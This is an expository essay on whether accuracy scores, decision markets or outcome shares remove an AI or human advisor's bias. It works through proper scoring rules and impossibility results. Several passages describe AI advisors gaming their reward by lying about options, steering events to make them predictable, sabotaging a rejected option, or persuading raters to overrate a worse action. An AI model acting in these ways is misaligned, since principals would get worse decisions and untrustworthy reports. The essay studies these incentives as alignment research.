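# Whether rewarding an AI advisor for accurate predictions or good outcomes removes its bias

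## What an advisor's bias is and how an accuracy score works

Advice is biased when the advisor prefers a decision other than the one that is best for the person who asked. A broker on commission has this problem, and so does a recommender system whose training rewards it for keeping people on a website. Economists and, more recently, AI safety researchers have studied two corrections: rewarding the advisor for the accuracy of its predictions, and rewarding it for how things go after the decision. Both ideas began with human experts, and they are attractive for AI systems because developers choose what a system's training rewards. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes one safety proposal of this kind, the "oracle", an AI that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own, and notes that an accuracy score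 could serve as its objective.

The principal is the person or body that receives the advice and makes the decision. The advisor is the human expert or AI system that reports predictions or recommends an action. Bias is the gap between the decision the advisor prefers and the decision that is best for the principal. Saying that an AI system "prefers" a decision means only that its training or instructions attach a higher reward to that decision, which is enough for the mathematics.

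### Advice without any payment

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of biased advice. Economists call it "cheap talk" because the advisor can send any message without penalty and the principal cannot check it. In the simplest version, the right decision is a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, such as the budget a project needs as a share of the largest possible budget. The advisor sees ω and sends a message. The principal sees only the message and chooses a number a.

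The principal's payoff is −(a − ω)², so the principal wants a to equal ω. The advisor's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², so the advisor wants a to equal ω + b, where b is the bias. For example, a project manager with b = 0.1 always wants more than the project needs, by a tenth of the scale.

The manager cannot keep reporting exactly what it sees. If the principal believed every number, a manager who saw 0.5 would announce 0.6 and get exactly the budget it wanted. A principal who foresees this subtracts 0.1 from every announcement, a manager who foresees the subtraction adds 0.2 to what it saw, and the gap between what the manager sees and what it announces keeps growing.

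A vague message can be stable, meaning that the manager has no reason to lie. Suppose the manager only ever says "low" or "high", and says "low" when ω is below some dividing point t. The principal's best response is to choose the middle of the interval the manager reports, which is t/2 for "low" and (t + 1)/2 for "high". A manager who sees exactly ω = t must be indifferent between the two messages, so its favourite decision, t + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two budgets. The halfway point is (2t + 1)/4, and setting it equal to t + 0.1 gives t = 0.3. "Low" then produces a budget of 0.15 and "high" a budget of 0.65, and a manager at the dividing point, who wants 0.4, is 0.25 away from both. A manager who sees 0.25 wants 0.35 and prefers "low", while one who sees 0.35 wants 0.45 and prefers "high", so neither gains by lying about which interval it is in.

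With a bias of 0.1, the manager cannot use three messages such as "low", "middle" and "high". The same indifference condition, which Wolitzky (2024) derives for the general case in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4. Two intervals have lengths of 0.3 and 0.7. With three, the second and third would exceed the first by 0.4 and 0.8, which already adds up to more than the whole scale. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), two messages require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12 (which 0.1 exceeds) and four a bias below 1/24. Above 1/4, the advisor can convey nothing.

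The bias makes the advice less detailed but does not raise the average budget. The principal chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average need. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), by Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, gives the principal's average squared error as the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12. That is about 0.031 with two messages, compared with 0.083 with no advice and zero with full disclosure. The advisor's own average loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the advisor could commit to telling the truth. Both would therefore gain from a device that made the advisor believable, and an accuracy payment is one candidate.

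Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this interval form under much more general preferences. In their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem still holds. The two-message outcome is the best that cheap talk can achieve at this bias, but it isn't guaranteed, because there is always also an equilibrium in which the principal ignores every message.

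Real advisors tend to disclose more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory work, including Cai and Wang's 2006 test of the theory, in which people passed on less information as interests diverged but still more than the most informative equilibrium permits. Their own experiment used eight language models as advisors. Each model received the value of ω, the bias and the payoff formula, and wrote one message. The models mostly wrote ω + b, the true value plus the bias. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure and 0 means none, the messages scored about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, where the equilibrium value is 0.18. When the prompt gave the equilibrium number of intervals, the four reasoning models could often state a correct interval (Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of messages), while the other four never did.

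This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's past messages, and it subtracted the constant exaggeration. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that vagueness would have lowered the models' payoff against such a receiver, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness raised their payoff. A user who did not know about the bias and took the model's number at face value would also have chosen a value 0.12 too high.

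### Payment for accuracy alone

Suppose the principal removes the advisor's interest in the decision and pays it only for accuracy. If the project's true need, ω, becomes known at the end of the year, the principal can pay the manager according to −(r − ω)², where r is the manager's report. The manager then does best by reporting ω, the principal sets the budget to match, and the average error falls from 0.031 to zero.

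Most advisors, though, don't know the answer and can only estimate its probability, so the payment has to reward them for reporting that estimate truthfully. Some payment rules that seem natural fail to do this. For example, a forecaster might be paid the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so that a forecast of 0.7 earns 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 expects to earn 0.58 by saying so and 0.7 by claiming the event is certain, so this rule rewards it for exaggerating even a mild opinion.

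A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. If an advisor's best estimate of the true probabilities is q, and S(p, q) is its expected score for reporting p, then a proper rule satisfies S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and a strictly proper rule allows equality only when p = q.

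Most of the literature uses two strictly proper rules, the logarithmic and the quadratic. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to the outcome that occurred. The penalty for misplaced certainty has no limit, since an advisor who gave probability zero to something that then happens receives minus infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, with its sign reversed, this score is the loss developers use to train large language models to predict text. The quadratic score is twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. If the forecast is p and the outcomes occur with probabilities q, the average score is 2p·q − |p|², where p·q multiplies the two lists of probabilities entry by entry and adds up the results, and |p|² is the sum of the squares of the probabilities in p. For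 two outcomes, the quadratic score is the Brier score on a different scale.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. If an advisor reports 0.7, the squares of the two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The advisor receives 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if the event happens and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it does not. Its average score, weighted by the true chances of 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.58. The table gives the same calculation for other reports.

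| Reported chance | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The report of 0.9 scores higher when the event happens, but the larger penalties in the rare cases when it doesn't outweigh that gain on average. With two outcomes, the average loss from a misreport is 2(p − q)², so an error of 0.2 in either direction lowers the average score by 0.08, while an error of 0.02 lowers it by less than 0.001.

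### Why every proper rule has the same shape

Mathematicians found out quite early what all proper rules have in common. According to the historical sketch in *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general characterization for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it in 2007 to general outcome spaces. Oesterheld and colleagues state the theorem for the finite case. A rule is proper exactly when some convex (bowl-shaped) function G exists such that

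S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at the point p. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, that is, when the bowl has no straight stretches.

G(q) is the average score of an honest advisor whose belief is q. Plotted against q, it is a curve that bends upward. Each report selects the straight line that touches the curve at the reported value, and the advisor's average score is the height of that line at its true belief. A line that touches an upward-bending curve never rises above it, so the advisor can do no better than report its true belief. For the quadratic rule and two outcomes, the curve is q² + (1 − q)². Reporting 0.9 selects the line 1.6q − 0.62, which meets the curve at q = 0.9, where both equal 0.82. At q = 0.7 the line is at 0.50, which is 0.08 below the curve. This difference is the penalty in the table.

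The curve also shows an honest advisor's expected score for different events. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast scores 0.50 on average when the chance is 0.5, 0.58 when it is 0.7, 0.82 when it is 0.9, and 1 when the outcome is certain. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score of an honest forecast also rises as the event becomes more predictable. A lopsided rule can have a curve whose lowest point is not at 0.5, but no strictly proper rule can give an honest advisor the same expected score at every belief, because the curve must be strictly convex and a flat line is not.

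An advisor who starts at 0.5 and can learn, through research, whether the chance is really 0.9 or 0.1 raises its expected score from 0.50 to 0.82. The rule therefore usefully rewards knowledge as well as honesty, though not always enough. If the advisor would give up more than 0.32 points to avoid the research, it will skip it and honestly report 0.5. The problem is that an advisor can also raise its score by making the event more predictable, without learning anything. An advisor who could push the chance from 0.7 to 0.9 would gain 0.24 with an honest forecast, three times what it would lose by misreporting 0.7 as 0.9. A steering incentive is a gain in reward that comes from changing the decision or the event rather than from being better informed or more honest.

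### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee of honesty assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". McCarthy stated this assumption in his 1956 paper, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. For advice, the condition on the principal is harder to meet than the one on the forecaster. A farmer who asks about rain before harvesting meets it because the harvest does not alter the weather, but a minister who asks whether unemployment will rise, and will cut taxes if the answer is yes, does not, because the tax cut could change unemployment. The guarantee can fail when forecasts guide a choice between options or when announcing a forecast itself changes the event.

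The guarantee also assumes that the advisor cares only about its expected score. This fails if the advisor still has a stake in the decision or dislikes risk. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example. An investor pays an analyst 100[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported chance that a project succeeds and x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The analyst believes the chance is 0.75. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst will therefore report 0.5, giving up 6.25 on average for a certain 75.

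According to Liu and Saona, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller showed in 2012 that risk-averse advisors in general shift their forecasts towards equal probabilities. An analyst with no opinion about the investment can still distort the forecast this way, and the distortion can change the decision. An investor who requires a chance of at least 0.6 would fund this project on the honest report but reject it on the cautious one.

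If the principal knows exactly how the advisor values money, it can adjust the payments to cancel the advisor's caution. Without that knowledge, fixed payments for each outcome can generally reveal only which of two outcomes the advisor thinks more likely, a limit that Liu and Saona attribute to work by Lambert in 2011. The principal can avoid this limit by using the score to set the advisor's chance of winning one fixed prize in a lottery, so a score of 93.75 becomes a 93.75 per cent chance. In the analyst's case, honesty gives an 81.25 per cent chance of the prize overall and the safe report gives 75 per cent. Because the only possible results are winning and not winning, a cautious person and a gambler both prefer the higher chance, provided they reason consistently about probabilities. Attitudes to risk are in principle a smaller problem with an AI system, because training that maximises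 the average score makes the system indifferent to risk, to the extent that the training succeeds.

### Three questions for any reward

The farmer's case shows what a successful reward looks like. The forecaster reports its true belief about rain. The farmer combines that belief with the value of the crop and makes the best choice for the farm, regardless of what the forecaster prefers. The forecaster cannot increase its reward by making the weather easier to predict. For any other scheme, we need to ask whether the advisor reports honestly, whether the decision is right for the principal, and whether the advisor can increase its reward by steering the outcome.

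A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. An advisor can make an event nearly certain and then forecast it honestly. It can also lie about an option's prospects without making the decision worse, if the principal was right to reject that option anyway.

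## Scoring forecasts of what each option would bring

The minister considering a tax cut can ask for a conditional forecast of unemployment for each option, instead of a single forecast. Each one predicts what unemployment would be if the minister chose that option. The minister can then follow the max decision rule, always choosing the option with the best forecast, and reward the advisor for accuracy at the end of the year. But the minister can score only one of the forecasts, since nobody will know what unemployment would have been under the rejected policy.

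The advisor's forecasts determine which option is chosen, and only the forecast for that option can be checked against what happens. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* that this can let an advisor score better by lying, even if it has no interest in the decision itself.

### How an accuracy score can favour the worse option

Suppose a company must hire one of two developers and wants its project finished on time. The advisor believes that developer A has a 0.5 chance of finishing on time and developer B a 0.25 chance. The company hires the developer with the higher forecast and pays the advisor 1 plus the logarithmic score. The chances and the payment come from Othman and Sandholm's example.

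With natural logarithms, an honest advisor receives 1 + ln 0.5, or about 0.31, whether or not A finishes on time. If the advisor instead reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the company hires B. Since 0.25 is B's true chance of finishing on time, the advisor expects to receive 1 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or about 0.44. (Logarithms to base 10 give 0.70 for honesty and 0.76 for lying, so the advisor expects more from lying in either base.) The company's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

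The advisor gains because B's result is easier to predict, so its expected score is higher for a probable failure than for an even chance of success. The quadratic score has the same effect, giving an expected 0.50 for honesty and about 0.63 for the lie.

### Two impossibility results

No payment rule, however elaborate, can make honesty about both developers strictly best if the company always hires the developer with the higher forecast. Suppose one advisor believes the chances are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, and another believes they are 0.5 and 0.2. Either honest report leads the company to hire A. Let x be the expected payment for the first report and y the expected payment for the second. Both advisors calculate the same x and y, because only A's result affects the payment and they agree about A. Strict honesty would require x > y for the first advisor and y > x for the second, which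 is impossible.

Othman and Sandholm's result covers every deterministic decision rule, meaning any rule under which the same forecasts always lead to the same action. The proof needs only two reports that lead to the same action and differ just in their forecast for the other action. Counting shows that such a pair always exists. With three possible forecasts for each developer, there are nine reports. Without such a pair, at most three reports could lead to A, one for each forecast about A, and at most three could lead to B, which would leave three reports without a decision.

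The company may not mind being misled about a developer it was right to reject. A weaker requirement, which Othman and Sandholm call quasi-strict properness, is that the score strictly rewards honesty about the action taken and does not reward lying about the others. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, corrected the original definition for ties. If both developers have a 0.5 chance, an advisor can report 0.4 for one and 0.5 for the other without losing anything. Chen and Kash's version permits this because the company still gets a true forecast of the developer it hires.

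Even this weaker requirement rules out the logarithmic and quadratic scores. Both are symmetric, meaning that the advisor's score depends only on the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, not on whether that outcome was a success or a failure. Let h(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the chance of success is p. The proof has three steps.

1. An advisor can always get the worse developer hired by understating the better one, and then forecast the worse one honestly. For this never to pay, h must not fall as the chance of success rises, so h(0.25) ≤ h(0.5) ≤ h(0.75).
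2. Under a symmetric score, h(0.25) = h(0.75), so all three values must be equal.
3. Strict honesty about the action taken requires h to be strictly convex, so h(0.5) must lie below the average of h(0.25) and h(0.75). This contradicts the second step.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on payments for advice, treats this result as a known limit for cases where the principal always follows the advice and sees only the chosen action's outcome.

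### A score that rises with the chance of success

Othman and Sandholm's repair is to treat success and failure differently. If the advisor's forecast for the action taken is p, it receives 1 − (1 − p)² after a success and −p² after a failure. When the true chance is q, the expected payment is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The term q² depends only on which developer the company hires, and (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting that developer's chance, so an honest advisor expects q². The advisor does best when the company hires the developer with the highest q and the forecast for that developer is exactly q.

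| Payment | Honest report, company hires A | Understating A, company hires B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + natural logarithm | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Quadratic | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Asymmetric | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Exaggerating B's chances doesn't help either. If the advisor claims B's chance is 0.6, the company hires B and the advisor expects to lose about 0.06.

The asymmetric score also changes the steering incentive. An advisor who could help A, raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, would increase its expected payment from 0.25 to 0.36, and one who could sabotage the project would gain nothing by doing so. This suits the company as long as the scored event is what the company wants. If the score depends only on whether the project finishes on time, an advisor with influence over A also gains when A meets the deadline by skipping testing.

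Chen and Kash showed that a score is proper for a given decision rule exactly when the expected score from honest reporting is a convex function of all the forecasts together, with zero slope for any action the principal won't take. For the max rule, the function can be the largest of the squared chances, which gives the asymmetric score. For a principal who always took the action whose chance was furthest from 0.5, it could be the largest squared distance from 0.5. The ordinary quadratic score is proper for that rule, so in effect it suits a principal who wants the most predictable option.

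The approach also works with more than two outcomes. If the principal assigns a value u to each outcome, and the forecasts imply an expected value U for the chosen action, the payment 2Uu − U² gives an honest advisor U² on average. The values must not be negative, since otherwise an expected loss would earn as much as an expected gain of the same size. The payment depends on the forecast only through U, so errors in the individual probabilities don't affect it if they leave U unchanged. Boeken and colleagues prove, in their own causal framework, that with a suitable conditional score, the highest-scoring forecast is correct for the action taken and leads to the highest utility for the principal.

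The company still learns little about the developer it rejects. In the example, the advisor can report any figure below 0.5 for B without penalty. If A then turns down the job, the company has no reliable forecast of B and can't tell whether to hire B or look elsewhere.

### Several forecasters in a decision market

Hanson proposed in 1999 that a group of traders should supply the forecasts through a "decision market". The market opens with a forecast for each action, and traders replace these forecasts one after another. When the market closes, the principal uses the final forecasts to choose an action, observes the result, and cancels all bets on the actions it rejected. Each trader receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, so the principal doesn't pay twice for the same information.

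Because of this subtraction, the asymmetric repair fails. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the market puts the chances at 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, and the last trader believes they are 0.8 and 0.75. If the trader corrects B to 0.75, the company still hires A, and the trader earns nothing because A's forecast has not changed. If the trader instead raises B to 0.81, the company hires B. The new forecast has an expected score of about 0.56, compared with 0.36 for the old one, so the trader expects to gain 0.20. (Chen and Kash print about 0.15, but the formula gives 0.20.) Any later trader with the same beliefs would have no reason to restore B to 0.75, because the company would then hire A and the trader would earn nothing.

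Every quasi-strictly proper score for the max rule allows some manipulation of this kind. If B is only slightly worse than A, a trader can get B hired by exaggerating slightly, and it loses almost nothing by doing so. The reward for correcting a very wrong forecast of B remains large, and the trader can collect it only if the company hires B.

Traders can also profit by understating the better option's chances. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports both beliefs truthfully, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing. If the trader reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company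 invests in solar, which the trader thinks is the worse investment. Under the quadratic score, the trader then expects to earn 2/9 for having corrected the solar forecast.

Chen and Kash discuss some partial remedies. A trader has no reason to lie if it trusts that the final forecasts will be right whatever it reports, but traders near the close can set those forecasts themselves and so have little reason to trust them. The principal could instead pay each trader the full score of its own forecast. This restores the incentive to be honest for a trader who expects to be last, but the total payment grows with the number of traders.

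### Random decisions with weighted scores

The first impossibility proof depends on an action that the principal certainly won't take. If every action has some chance of being taken, every forecast might be tested, but randomness alone doesn't solve the problem. Chen and Kash consider a principal who chooses each of two actions with a probability proportional to its forecast. The score they use is strictly proper for a single advisor under that rule. When a market using this score already shows the correct chances of 0.8 and 0.7, the next trader has an expected gain of only 0.005 from changing both to 0.75, but the change removes the information about which action is better.

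Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a construction that works. The principal gives every action a positive probability and divides the score by the probability of the action it actually takes. Let φ(A) and φ(B) be the probabilities of hiring A and B, and let S(A) and S(B) be the expected ordinary scores of the two forecasts. The advisor's expected payment is

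φ(A) × S(A)/φ(A) + φ(B) × S(B)/φ(B) = S(A) + S(B).

The hiring probabilities cancel out of the advisor's expected payment, although its forecasts can still influence them. Each forecast counts as if it were tested separately, so under a strictly proper score the advisor maximizes its expected payment only by being honest about both developers. The probabilities also cancel in the difference between two traders' scores, so the method works in a market. Chen and colleagues compare it to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being chosen, and the assistant divides the mark by that chance, students have no reason to neglect the questions that are unlikely to be chosen.

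Suppose the company hires the developer with the higher forecast 99 per cent of the time and the other one 1 per cent of the time. Under the quadratic score, honest forecasts for A and B have a total expected score of 0.50 + 0.625 = 1.125. Reporting 0.2 for A reverses the hiring probabilities, but it also lowers the expected score for A's forecast to 0.32. The total falls by 0.18 to 0.945, so the lie that raised the advisor's expected score before now lowers it.

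The company's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.4975, which is a small loss when the worse option is a slower developer. If the worse option might bankrupt the company, a 1 per cent chance of taking it could outweigh everything the company learns from the forecasts.

The payments also become erratic. When the company hires A, the honest advisor receives about 0.51. In the one case in a hundred when it hires B, the company multiplies the score by 100, so the advisor receives 87.5 if B is late and owes 12.5 if B is on time. More than half of the advisor's expected payment comes from this rare case. An advisor who had given B no chance of finishing on time would owe 100 if B did. The cancellation holds on average, but an advisor that dislikes risk may not judge the payment by its average.

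Reducing the chance of the worse action to 0.1 per cent would multiply the rare payments by ten again. As the chance approaches zero, the principal's worst possible loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues derive a minimum probability for the action by dividing the largest unweighted payment it could trigger by the principal's budget. Under the quadratic score, the score of a forecast that starts at 0.5 can improve by at most 0.5, so a budget of 50 always permits a probability of 1 per cent, while a budget of 5 may require 10 per cent. The principal can give all the remaining probability to the best action.

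Strict honesty in a market requires every action to have a positive probability. A single advisor allows some exceptions, but Chen and colleagues show that forecasts arbitrarily close to each exception would still require the principal to risk every action. Advisors needn't know the exact probabilities, but they must believe that the principal will accept the result of the draw. A company that has just learned that B is slower has good reason to hire A even if the draw selects B, and Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to follow the draw is not credible. I think this is a more serious obstacle than the size of the payments, because a principal can set aside a budget in advance but can't easily stop itself from cancelling a bad draw.

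The guarantee is also limited to traders who consider only their current forecast. A trader who trades repeatedly may still mislead the others and profit later by correcting them. Chen and colleagues also assume that experts affect the future only through the principal's choice. An advisor who could interfere with B's work would gain under the weighted quadratic score by making sure that B failed, because a certain failure is easy to predict. Weighting the asymmetric score instead would remove this incentive, since its expected value rises only with the chance of success.

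Random choices are easier to accept when the principal has to experiment anyway. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents that each held part of the information about a repeated choice, where the best action depended on the circumstances. The agents learned from strictly proper decision scores. A system that learns by trial must sometimes take actions that look inferior, so the random choices that give agents an incentive to forecast honestly also help the system learn.

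### What changes when traders buy securities

Traders in most real prediction markets buy securities instead of reporting probabilities. Each security pays a fixed sum if an event happens, and its price serves as the forecast. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) adapted this to decisions in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. Each of their securities names an action, which the principal takes with probability φ, and an outcome. It pays 1/φ if the principal takes that action and the outcome follows, and nothing otherwise. They prove that this payout gives traders the same expected profit as the weighted scores.

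Suppose the company will hire B with a probability of 1 per cent, and a security costing $0.25 pays $100 if the company hires B and B finishes on time. A trader who thinks B has a 0.3 chance of finishing on time if hired values the security at 0.01 × 0.3 × $100 = $0.30 and buys. If the price didn't rise as the trader bought, 40 securities would cost $10. The trader can lose no more than that, so the company needn't pursue anyone for a debt after a bad forecast.

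However, the trader loses the whole $10 whenever the company hires A, whereas a weighted score would have charged the trader nothing for a forecast about B. The company owes $4,000 if it hires B and B is on time. Traders can buy any number of securities, so a deposit fixed in advance may not cover the company's losses. Wang and Pfeiffer show that short selling, in which traders in effect sell securities to the company, can shift this open-ended liability back to the traders, and that outside insurers could take on part of it. These designs change who bears the risk, but the company must still be willing to hire the worse developer.

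### Avoiding the random draw

Some proposals keep the decision deterministic by changing what the principal scores. *Beyond Self-Resolution* includes proxies and outcomes observed before the decision in its list of alternatives, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) develops the proxy approach. For instance, the company might give both developers a short trial task and score the forecasts of how each will perform. It sees both results whichever developer it later hires, so an ordinary strictly proper score works again. The advice is useful only to the extent that performance on the trial predicts performance on the real project. Other proposals use the real outcome but make two predictors compete or give the advisor a share of the result.

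## Paying the advisor a share of the result

An advisor that receives one per cent of a project's profit earns most when the company takes the most profitable action, so it recommends that action. The company doesn't need to test forecasts for the options it turns down. Even a tiny share is enough if the advisor has no other interest in the decision and already has the information it needs. But a fixed share gives the advisor no reason to predict the profit accurately, and the company may need a prediction to plan its spending.

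Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, worked out what else such a payment can achieve. In their model, the advisor recommends an action and predicts its result. The principal follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the advisor by a decision scoring rule, a formula that depends on the prediction and the outcome. The principal's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the principal, such as the profit. Its expected utility is the average utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A decision scoring rule is proper if recommending the action with the highest expected utility and predicting its result truthfully maximizes the advisor's expected payment.

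Chen and colleagues showed that a principal can get a single expert to recommend the action the principal prefers. Oesterheld and Conitzer later described every proper rule for a principal who maximises expected utility and never chooses at random.

### Why the payment can reward only the expected result

Using the quadratic score to reward an advisor for predicting the outcome accurately can lead it to recommend a bad action, as Oesterheld and Conitzer show. Suppose a project can end in ten ways, one of them a complete failure. The best action makes all ten equally likely, while a bad action makes the failure certain. An honest prediction scores 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the advisor recommends the bad one.

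Adding a share of the profit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the company pays ten times the utility plus the quadratic score, an action worth 0.05 more than another adds 0.5 to the advisor's payment, but the other action can still add 0.9 by being easier to predict. With a larger share, the advisor picks the worse action only when the two are closer in value.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other formula avoids this. When two actions have the same expected utility, a proper rule must pay the same for honest advice about either. If it paid noticeably more for one, it would still pay more for a slightly worse version of that action than for the other action, and the advisor would recommend the worse version.

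It follows that the advisor can misdescribe the risk of an action at no cost. Consider three predictions with an expected profit of 0.5:

- "steady": the profit is certain to be 0.5;
- "gamble": the profit is 0 or 1, with equal chances;
- "mixed": an even chance of being in the steady case or the gamble case.

An honest advisor earns the same amount on average, k, whether the report is "steady", "gamble" or "mixed". For "mixed", k is the average of what the advisor earns for that report when the truth is "steady" and when it is "gamble". Neither amount can exceed k, because lying would then pay more than honesty. Since the two amounts average k, both must equal k. An advisor who knows that the profit is steady can therefore report "mixed" and lose nothing.

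The company can reward an accurate estimate of the expected profit, but not of the spread of possible profits or the chance of bankruptcy. (The theorem does not cover extreme cases in which the best or worst outcome is certain.) When the only possible outcomes are success and failure, this restriction has no effect, because the expected utility then determines the probability of success.

The principal can obtain more information in two ways. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the principal can have private information, such as whether a rival has entered the market, and ask the advisor for a recommendation in each case. The principal can then add an ordinary proper score for the advisor's forecast of that information, since no recommendation makes it easier to predict. The principal can also divide the work between two experts. In one of their examples, an expert who knows the best action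 receives a share of the utility, and a second expert receives a quadratic score for predicting the result of that action. The second expert has no reason to lie as long as its forecast can't change the decision.

### Why the payment must rise in a straight line

The second finding is that, for any given prediction, the payment must be an affine function of the utility the principal obtains, meaning a fixed amount plus a constant multiple of that utility. The multiple can't be negative, or the advisor would recommend the worst action.

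If the advisor's payment is a nonlinear function of the result, the advisor cares about risk as well as the average result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, mention a payment that grows exponentially with utility. Under this payment, a safe action that yields 0.6 for certain pays the advisor e^0.6, or about 1.82. A gamble that yields 0 or 1 with equal chances is worth 0.5 to the company on average, but it pays the advisor an average of (1 + e)/2, or about 1.86, so the advisor recommends the gamble.

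### Selling shares at a rising price

The principal can reward accuracy by making both the fixed amount and the multiple depend on the prediction. The third finding is that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the project, each of which pays the utility the principal obtains. The principal publishes a price schedule in which each share costs at least as much as the one before, and the advisor buys until the next share would cost more than it expects the share to pay. The number of shares it buys therefore reveals the expected utility of the action it recommends.

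If m is the predicted utility and y is the utility obtained, the simplest rule that rewards both the recommendation and the prediction is

payment = my − m²/2.

The advisor receives m shares, each of which pays y. The price of the next small fraction of a share, per whole share, equals the number of shares the advisor already holds, so m shares cost m²/2 in total. An advisor whose recommended action is worth 0.6 on average keeps buying until it has 0.6 of a share. If the true expected utility is μ, the expected payment is

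mμ − m²/2 = μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2.

As with the asymmetric score, the first term rewards the better action and the second penalises a wrong prediction. The table shows the payments when the expected utility is 0.6 for action A and 0.4 for action B.

| Recommendation and prediction | Expected value of the shares | Price of the shares | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, predicting 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
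| A, predicting 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| B, predicting 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B, predicting 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The price schedule must be the same for every action, since an advisor who could buy shares in B more cheaply might recommend B for that reason. Within that limit, the principal can choose from many schedules. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this result from a theorem in Frongillo and Kash's *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), which covers any payment whose expected value is an affine function of the advisor's beliefs. As with ordinary scoring rules, an honest advisor's expected payment must be convex, but here it must also never fall as the expected utility rises.

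Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score is twice this rule. With y = 1 for success and y = 0 for failure, 2(my − m²/2) is 2m − m², or 1 − (1 − m)², after a success and −m² after a failure. So an accuracy score that leads to the right decision already rewarded success. A principal that acts on the forecast and sees only the chosen action's result can't reward accuracy properly without also rewarding good outcomes. Both rules also give the advisor the same incentive to steer the result, because it gains by improving the result and not by making it more predictable.

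### When the measured result is wrong

All of this assumes that y is the utility the principal actually obtained. Someone has to turn the outcome into a number, either by writing a formula in advance or by judging the outcome afterwards. Judging afterwards is easier in one respect, because the principal only has to assess the outcome that occurred. Either way, the advisor's payment depends on the measured utility.

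Suppose the company's managers rate the project from 0 to 1 at the end of the year. Action A is worth 0.6 and would be rated 0.6. Action B is worth 0.3, but the advisor can recommend it in a persuasive report that presents early losses as a sign of progress, and managers who read the report will rate B 0.8. Under the rule my − m²/2, the advisor earns 0.18 by honestly recommending A and predicting 0.6. Recommending B and predicting 0.8 earns it 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. If the managers rated B correctly, the advisor could earn at most 0.045 from it.

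The advisor recommends B and the company loses 0.3. The company can't detect the problem by checking the advisor's predictions, because the advisor predicted 0.8 and the managers recorded 0.8. No other price schedule would help, since every proper rule rewards the action with the highest measured utility.

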